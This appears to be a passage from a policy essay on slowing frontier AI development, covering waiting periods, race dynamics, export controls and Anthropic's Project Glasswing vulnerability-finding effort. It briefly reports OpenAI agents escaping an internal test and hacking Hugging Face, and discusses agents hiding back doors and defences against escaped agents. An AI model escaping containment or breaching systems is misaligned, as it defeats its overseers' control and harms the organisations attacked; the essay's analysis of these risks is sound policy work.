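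In the same essay, Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In September he had written that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman came closer to abstention that day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the limits would be "evolving". Downes (2026), commenting on the piece, took this to mean there would be no limits.

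### How much a waiting period slows development

Suppose that building the next model would take D days of work with the old model's help, and that the new model makes the work s times as fast. A company that uses the new model at once finishes in D/s days. If it waits w days first, it works at the old speed for that time and finishes in

w + (D − w)/s

days. The wait therefore costs it w × (1 − 1/s) days. The table takes D as 180 days.

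| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 120 days | 125 days | 140 days | 150 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A waiting period does little while models help only moderately with AI development. It matters much more in the bottom row, where development is nearly automatic and a new generation could otherwise appear every few weeks. That is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Some of that help would come from older models anyway, so the newest model's own speed-up is probably less than a factor of 2.

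Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to commercial pressure, though Amodei called the 14-day wait a first small step and said it might grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the capabilities he fears, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

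With a speed-up of 2, the 14-day wait would put Anthropic about a week behind a rival that doesn't wait, while a 90-day wait would put it more than six weeks behind. The same would happen with every generation. The difference roughly indicates how much restraint a leading company thinks it can exercise alone. Anthropic did accept one longer delay when it put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

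Amodei also wrote that if American companies together slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weights models, many of them Chinese, at about four months. If a slowdown delayed each generation of American models by 45 days, a lead of that size would be gone within three generations. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. That would require China to slow down too or export controls on chips to widen the lead, and he wants both. So far the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but doesn't slow development.

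### How leaders influence other developers

A leading company can set an example by showing that careful practices are possible, so that others feel pressure to match them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". The best evidence for it is the spread of scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and by June 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own, although no law required it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes the essay in which Amodei noted this.

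The example of letting in evaluators is more recent and harder to judge. Seventeen days after Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA joined Anthropic in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, so Anthropic's example was at most one cause. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

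Shared technical standards can spread faster than safety practices when they help companies sell more. In late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. Anthropic's release clearly changed what its rivals did, and it made agents easier to build. Agreement on safety tests has been slower. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems, but the tests and standards are still to come.

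A company's restrictions on its customers work badly when a competitor will serve those customers without them. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were soon reportedly negotiating the deal Anthropic had turned down, while nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist. Suppliers could have more influence. If NVIDIA refused to sell chips to developers without outside evaluators, it would affect even companies that ignore Anthropic's example, but the accord doesn't require it to refuse anyone.

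Leading companies can also influence their rivals through hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because a small number of researchers are in great demand, but he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. The July letter offers some independent support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's official endorsement of the letter, in which the company accepted that the world might one day need to slow AI development. However, pressure from staff can't influence a secret state programme or a developer that hires from a different pool of people.

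Lobbying has helped pass a law on transparency, but not yet one that slows AI development. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as some already did voluntarily. The governor signed it that September. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for much more, including a government power to block or reverse releases of models that fail safety standards. Eleven weeks after his September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for his latest proposals. Part of the problem may be who is asking, since Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that Washington is losing patience with AI leaders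 in general.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is for a leading company to hold back alone. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened this exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would also have to admit how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

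The third version, from February 2026, went further by separating what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and by dropping the general promise to stop alone. Anthropic explained its policy with the weakest-link argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. OpenAI had made a similar change to its own framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

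Conditional promises can support a norm as well as undermine it. In the threshold model, if ten developers would each defect only after one rival does, all ten hold back, and each can see that defecting would lead the other nine to follow. But one developer with a threshold of 0, meaning it defects without waiting for a rival, would lead all the others to defect. The promises would work better if a company abandoned restraint only after several rivals had done so, or only after a rival overtook it. Anthropic's condition that it must be in the lead is close to the second option.

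### Developers who kept releasing agents

Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but Meta was not among the four developers whose leaders backed the slowdown on 12 September. It signed the accord at the end of September. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, and claimed the best results so far on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index, the same as Kimi K3 and 14 points below Claude Opus 5.5. A release at that level puts little pressure on the leading developers for now.

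Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days after Muse Wonder. Moonshot had removed some hacking material from the training data, but it had no part in the American effort, and Berkowitz found no similar change in attitude in China. The supporters of the slowdown hadn't asked anyone to close the route that Moonshot used. Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open models, but said it had never advocated banning them, as Willison reports.

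The slowdown's supporters kept building agents. On the day of the accord, OpenAI held its developer conference and presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant. This was consistent with its commitments, because OpenAI had promised to be careful about speed but had never promised to stop building agents. A slowdown could therefore meet its own goals while the number of agents in use kept growing.

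### What the export controls of June could reach

The US government can enforce restraint within days when it wants to. In June 2026 an executive order set out a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

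This is stronger evidence of changed conduct than anything the companies achieved by setting an example. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a rival, and it complied when the government asked. Fear of cyberattacks prompted both interventions, which officials improvised, according to Axios. But a penalty can support a norm only if developers know what would trigger it, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

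The controls also covered only part of the danger. They could keep a model from customers, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and Amodei worries most about what developers do with new models in their own research. The Commerce Department could not withdraw a Chinese model either. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and published its weights in the same month that Anthropic's models returned.

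The defection formula gives a sense of how much national enforcement might help. Suppose that three of the five developers with a 2% chance each of defecting in a given year are American and two are Chinese. If American penalties cut the chance for the American developers to 0.2%, the chance of at least one defection within ten years falls from 63.6% to 37%. Nearly all of the remaining risk would come from the two Chinese developers, which the penalties don't reach. Such enforcement would be very useful, but it can't replace an agreement with China and a way of verifying it.

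### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that industry leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs. If they came to $10 million a year, for example, they would take up 0.1% of a large company's $10 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $20 million. Sacks added that such rules don't suit the many small custom models that businesses now use. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic wants to slow a race it is winning.

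The usual answer is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that some measures apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although start-ups dispute that this spares them the extra work. But a small company can take a published model, train it further as an agent and stay below the revenue limit, and safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and customise. A rule based on what a model can do would cover that company, but it would also bring back some of the burden Sacks objects to.

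Sacks had argued in September that if the companies believed what they said, they could slow down without waiting for a law. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets this challenge, since the company gave up time in a race without any guarantee that others would do the same. The 14-day wait is weaker evidence of the companies' motives because they give up so little by waiting. A rule that a company wants for selfish reasons may still reduce the danger, so legislators have to judge the proposals separately from the people who make them.

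### Proposals to stop building some agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a norm about agents themselves in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, respectively, the model chooses between set paths, decides which tools to use and how, and decides whether to take another step. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, and they oppose building systems at the top level but accept agents that leave people in control.

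One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other warning systems. A fully autonomous system might not have stopped to check. The example supports keeping a person in charge of decisions that can't be undone, but it is less relevant to an agent that books train tickets.

The ranking has an advantage over a limit on capability, because a company can tell from its own software what a model is allowed to decide. But a user can move a system up a level by removing an approval step, and Gwern's argument about speed gives companies a reason to do so. Coding agents already write and run programs all day, usually within limits a person has set. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which had just released a free library for building agents that act by writing code. If their own employer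 was helping people approach the line, companies with more to gain were unlikely to stay far from it.

Others argue that people should govern agents rather than avoid them. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI set out ways to do this in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). Whoever deploys an agent would first test whether it is reliable enough for the task. The agent would need a person's approval for important actions, a second AI system would monitor it, and somebody would always be able to shut it down. A company can follow these practices and still sell agents, so the practices are much easier to spread by example than abstention is.

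Careful practices also leave far more agents in use than abstention would. If they make each builder ten times less likely to cause a disaster, but there are a hundred times as many builders, the total risk is roughly ten times higher, provided each builder's risk is small. A defector can also ignore the practices as easily as a ban, so people who favour governing agents need something that protects against builders who don't comply. Amodei expects well-made AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, a company that gives up agents may also give up a defence.

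## Project Glasswing and the case for putting defenders in place first

The second main reply to the objection relies on defence. Its supporters expect somebody to build a dangerous agent whatever the norms, and want the world to be ready for it. Amodei's hope that well-made AI will protect people from badly made AI is one example of this view. Anthropic tried the idea in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to a model with unusual hacking skills so that they could fix their software before attackers had a model as capable.

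### Why a late agent might fail

A dangerous agent that appeared tomorrow would find plenty of faulty software and few people prepared for it. If a defector builds the same agent after defenders have had years to prepare, programmers may have repaired the faults it would have used, banks and laboratories may be watching for it, and many other people may be running AI that is at least as capable. If the agent had to get past all of these defenses, one builder would no longer be enough, and the third premise of the argument would be false.

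Drexler makes this case by distinguishing supercapabilities from superpowers. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards, such as finding software flaws faster than all human experts together. Bostrom defined a superpower more strictly, as an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent could therefore have a hacking superpower in a world without comparable AI and lose it once everyone else had similar systems, even if its own abilities stayed the same.

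Drexler expects very capable AI services to exist before dangerous agents do, and he would use them to prepare. AI systems would compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations could favour the attackers' methods, and the defenders could add resources until they won by a wide margin. People would then put the winning defences in place before anyone attacked. After that, they would monitor what untrusted actors could physically do and step in when they saw a threat.

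The great advantage of starting early is that defenders can try a design, see it fail and try another, which is hardly possible during an attack. Drexler also points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of their security. But the surveillance he describes must reliably limit everyone's physical capabilities, which seems closer to the inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty than to antivirus software. He leaves open how rival powers would agree to it.

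Karnofsky, who had recommended building AI as tools in 2012, made a similar argument ten years later. He hoped that cautious developers could together stop incautious ones from releasing dangerous systems, or stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. He thought that if the cautious developers gave up AI entirely, the incautious ones would probably end up with the stronger systems. He wanted cautious developers to release AI only once they were confident it was safe, but then to do so urgently. Safe AI could find and repair security holes, and it would compete with dangerous AI for money and allies. He admitted that developers would be inclined to overrate the safety of their own systems, which is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on their judgement.

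Bengio and colleagues partly accept this argument too. They write that treaties and regulations can reduce the risk of a rogue system but can't remove it, and that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself. They differ from Karnofsky mainly on the order of events. Researchers would first build Scientist AI and use it to investigate whether anyone can make such an agent safe, and how. An untrusted agent given the same research job might propose code with a hidden back door. In their view, abstention could be a stage on the way to a defending agent, and it might last a long time if no one can make such an agent safe.

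Good defences could also reduce the risk from defection by more than a lower q suggests. With fifty actors at 2% a year, and a separate 10% chance of catastrophe from each defection, the ten-year risk was 63.2%. If there is instead a 90% chance that the world's defences can stop every agent defectors build in that decade, and a 10% chance that they can stop none, the ten-year risk can't exceed 10%, however many actors defect. The first defection is as dangerous as before, but later ones add no risk because the same defences hold or fail every time. This is the most favourable assumption for the defenders, and it only works if they keep improving as fast as the agents they face.

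### Byrnes's objections

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that powerful, well-behaved AI would fail to stop out-of-control AI in many scenarios. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve the problem.

One of his reasons is an imbalance between attack and defence. Suppose a hospital's software has twenty unrepaired flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of getting in. Repairing ten of the flaws lowers that chance only to 65%, and repairing eighteen lowers it to 19%. Most of the benefit comes from the later repairs, so defenders need enough time to finish them.

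Once inside, however, an attacker who wants to do serious damage usually has to take further steps without being noticed, and the defender needs to notice only one of them. If a defender has a 20% chance of noticing each of ten steps, about 11% of attacks stay hidden to the end. An agent that could simply try again would succeed at least once in twenty attempts about 90% of the time, so the defender has to use the first detection to shut the attacker out for good. Whether attack is easier than defense therefore depends on the system and on how the defender responds to a detection.

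Byrnes also thought that people might not trust good AI enough to let it defend them. That distrust is reasonable, because an AI system with the power to change every important computer would cause a catastrophe if it went wrong. But people can trust a system with part of the job by letting it look for flaws and write repairs, and having an engineer approve each change. The evidence from Glasswing suggests that this takes a lot of time.

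A related worry is that responsible people are reluctant to use AI aggressively and have limited resources. A law-abiding defender can't break into a hospital's network to install a missing repair, while an attacker is willing to break in to do harm. But law-abiding people have courts, police and most of the world's chips on their side, and a government could order hospitals to install urgent repairs within a week. An escaped agent would have to steal computing power or earn the money for it while hiding what it was. These advantages are large if governments use them, but part of Byrnes's point is that governments may not.

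Byrnes saw only drastic options left. Somebody could forcibly prevent the creation of all AGI, build friendly AGI that doesn't let people correct it or switch it off, or set up a huge defence after a first catastrophe. He thought none of these was likely. The first option is enforced abstention, so a person who finds defence hopeless still needs a way to stop a developer who builds AGI anyway.

### The dilemma for abstention

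If the defenders use agents more capable than a policy of abstention allows, somebody has already built what the policy forbids. If they don't, supporters of abstention have to show that AI without goals can defend people quickly enough against AI that acts on its own.

One possible solution is to license a single agent to defend against the others. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 2% yearly chance of defecting, and each defection has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 1% a year. If the licensed agent cut the chance of catastrophe from each defection from 10% to 1%, the total would fall to about 0.1% a year. Licensing would therefore reduce the overall risk only if the agent's own chance of causing a catastrophe were below about 0.9% a year, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that beforehand. If one country held the only permitted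 superhuman agent, some rival states would probably try to build their own or sabotage it.

A milder option is for defenders to use agents just below the limit. Abstention, as most people would practise it, would still allow a program that checks code all night. Thousands of modest agents with years to prepare might well hold off one stronger agent, especially if the defector has little hardware and its agent is only slightly over the limit. The policy would need a limit high enough to allow useful defenders and low enough to exclude dangerous agents, and nobody knows whether such a limit exists.

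It is easier to imagine defenders doing without agents when they are preparing than in an emergency. An engineer could ask a system like Scientist AI how likely it is that a certain message would crash a certain program, test the answer and write a repair. If finding a flaw takes two days and people then need 28 days to check it, fix it and install the fix, an agent that finds flaws a hundred times faster only shortens the process from 30 days to just over 28. This is the reverse of Gwern's argument about human delay, since a fast agent gives the defender little advantage as long as people do most of the work.

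A delay in responding to an attack could decide the outcome. A non-agentic system could still estimate the chance that a computer is under attack, and ordinary software could disconnect the machine when the estimate passes a threshold. Such a program takes a single fixed action and would count as an agent only in a very weak sense. It would be a crude defence, because an attacker who learned to trigger false alarms could use it to shut down a hospital. A more flexible defence would need to choose among many actions over many steps, and the better it became at this, the closer it would be to an agent.

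Gwern's argument also applies to defenders. If human checks slow them down, they have a strong reason to drop the checks, and a security company that does so can promise customers faster protection than one that keeps them. Defence that began as non-agentic could gradually become agentic without anyone deciding to end abstention.

The best evidence on AI defence comes from an agent. Anthropic attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Glasswing, to its skill in agentic coding and reasoning. It also reports that the model found nearly all of the first flaws without human steering. A predictor of equal ability might find the same flaws if people asked it the right questions, but confirming this would take a separate trial. Attackers could also use such a predictor to find unrepaired flaws, so its owner would have to control who could use it.

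### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. It argued that other developers would soon have similar models and might release them carelessly.

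Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. It sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reports that by 22 May the partners, then about fifty, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with the help of an older Claude model. On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, including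 suppliers of power, water and health care, which brought the total to about 200. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

Outsiders disagreed about how much better Mythos was than other models. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. This partly supports Schneier's claim in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. If ordinary public models can find many of the same flaws, both attackers and defenders outside the project could have started without Mythos.

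*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, found the clearest progress in simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The case for defence depends on the answer, because if the model can break into neglected networks but not well-defended ones, anyone with time to prepare could protect themselves.

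Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and published running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) has the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) has the latest.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
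| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The November total of reports comes from a much longer list of 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked about a sixth of the list and judged 94% of those flaws to be real. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits the pace. It had also sent maintainers more than 3,000 reports without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request.

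Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. They were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and not every report from Mythos was good. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, writes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings. One was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were wrong.

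Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only the flaws that somebody had already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. The two sets of totals give a better idea of the delay. Even if all 629 patches in November were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or about 61%, still had no known patch more than five months later. (The true share may be somewhat lower. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic later removed duplicates from its count, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.)

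Companies patched their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Open-source maintainers patched 532 between May and November, or about 3 a day. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, but Anthropic argues convincingly that companies are faster because they can order their staff to fix their own programs, while open-source repairs usually have to wait for a volunteer.

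The severity of the flaws is also in doubt. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's main page listed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed. Garrity works for a security company that sells its own products, but anyone can check these discrepancies. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding, so once it releases the details, anyone can confirm that it had the finding when it published the hash and hasn't altered it since. But readers still can't judge the thousands of flaws whose details remain secret.

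The project has still been useful. It led to hundreds of repairs to software that much of the internet relies on, including some for critical flaws. In wolfSSL, which protects connections on billions of devices, Mythos found a way to forge the certificate used to verify that a bank's website is genuine. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

### Whether the head start was long enough

A head start protects a system only if somebody finds the flaw, checks it, writes a patch and installs it before attackers get a comparable tool. It is hard to say when attackers got one after Glasswing, because different people got different tools.

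On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so an attacker didn't get the full ability. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that the already public GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The head start ended most clearly on 4 November, 211 days after the announcement, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute had found it comparable to Mythos 5, Anthropic's slightly improved model from June. In early June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open one arrived after five.

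The table follows three hypothetical flaws found by Mythos on 7 April. Two weeks for a typical patch is Anthropic's average, and 45 days for installation is how long the industry usually waits after a patch before publishing the flaw's details. The other figures are assumptions.

| Flaw | Checking and reporting | Writing the patch | Installing it | Protected on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a company's own program | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | 21 April |
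| In a well-run open-source project | 60 days | 14 days | 45 days | 4 August |
| In an overstretched open-source project | 120 days | 90 days | 60 days | 2 January 2027 |

The first flaw is fixed before anyone else has a similar model. The second is still open when Fable 5 comes out but is fixed three months before K3.1 Pro. The third stays open for 59 days after anyone with the hardware can run a model that can exploit it. Faster discovery would hardly help, because even if a flaw is found on the first day, it takes people 270 days to get to it.

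Real open-source software seems to have been closer to the third case than the second. Two days before Moonshot published the weights, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch, and most of the possible flaws on Anthropic's list had not reached a maintainer. In the earlier example of a hospital with twenty flaws, patching one in eight would lower an attacker's chance of getting in only from 88% to about 85%. Patches also protect nobody until users install them, and installation is a weakest-link task, unlike finding flaws, which is a best-shot one. Anthropic doesn't count installations.

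The backlog was growing, too. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to open-source maintainers, who patched about 3. At that rate, the maintainers would need until August 2030 to clear the reports they already had, and each new model may find flaws that the last one missed. A 211-day head start on each new generation would not be enough for defenders who fall further behind every time. They need to patch flaws faster or write programs with fewer of them. Anthropic expects AI to help with both, and its partners already use Mythos to write patches and check code before release.

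Raw counts probably overstate the problem. Anthropic sends out the most serious findings first, many flaws are hard to exploit in practice, and attackers have to find them too. Epoch AI's sceptics also noted that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. This is some evidence that today's models can't easily cause one, though it doesn't show how much defenders contributed.

Organisations are racing to patch the flaws that AI has found, and a hasty patch can break a working system. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that outages had hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on hasty patching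 of flaws found by AI. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

Installing more patches raises the risk of an outage. If each patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing one, an organisation that installs 200 a year has an 18% chance of at least one outage. If the number of patches rises fivefold, as it did in one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks, the chance is 63%. More careful testing would lower the risk, but flaws stay open while the tests run. An organisation that has suffered one bad outage may well install the next patch more slowly.

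In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. Glasswing had by then been running for more than three months, but Hugging Face was not among the launch partners Anthropic named. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, which fits the looser form of the objection. The breaches also show that repairing the world's most important software first leaves many other targets exposed, including companies that know a good deal about AI.

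Glasswing also depended on a developer's restraint. Defenders got months to prepare because Anthropic, which had the model first, chose not to sell it. If the developer had published the weights twelve days after launch, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, defenders would have had only those twelve days. Moonshot's rule on hacking skills would have delayed publication, but the next developer to take the lead may have no such rule. Putting defenders in place first therefore still requires a norm that leading developers delay release for some months, which is much less demanding than a norm that everyone give up agents forever.

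### Harm that a patch can't prevent

Computer security is a good field for testing the case for putting defenders in place first. Engineers can usually agree on whether a flaw is real, they can fix it without changing anything else users care about, and the fix is very easy to copy. If defenders struggle to use a head start in computer security, they are likely to struggle more in fields without these conditions.

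Biology lacks most of them. AI might help researchers identify a weakness in human immunity to some new disease, but nobody can fix that weakness overnight. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but manufacturing billions of doses and persuading people to accept them took much longer. A contagious disease also spreads by itself, so an attacker doesn't need to target each victim separately. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air or stocks of protective masks, work against many diseases and could be ready before anyone knows which one to expect. These are closer to what Drexler had in mind, but we can't judge from Glasswing's record how well they would work.

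Political harm is harder still to defend against, because people don't agree on what counts as a flaw. An agent might legally gain influence by making money, hiring staff, giving officials good advice and supporting candidates who favour it. Karnofsky hoped that safe AI would leave dangerous AI with fewer allies and less money, but a voter or a minister can't easily tell which kind they are dealing with. A defender that tried to block persuasive messages would have to decide which opinions people may hear. Many citizens would reasonably fear giving a government or an AI company that power, even if no rogue agent ever appeared.
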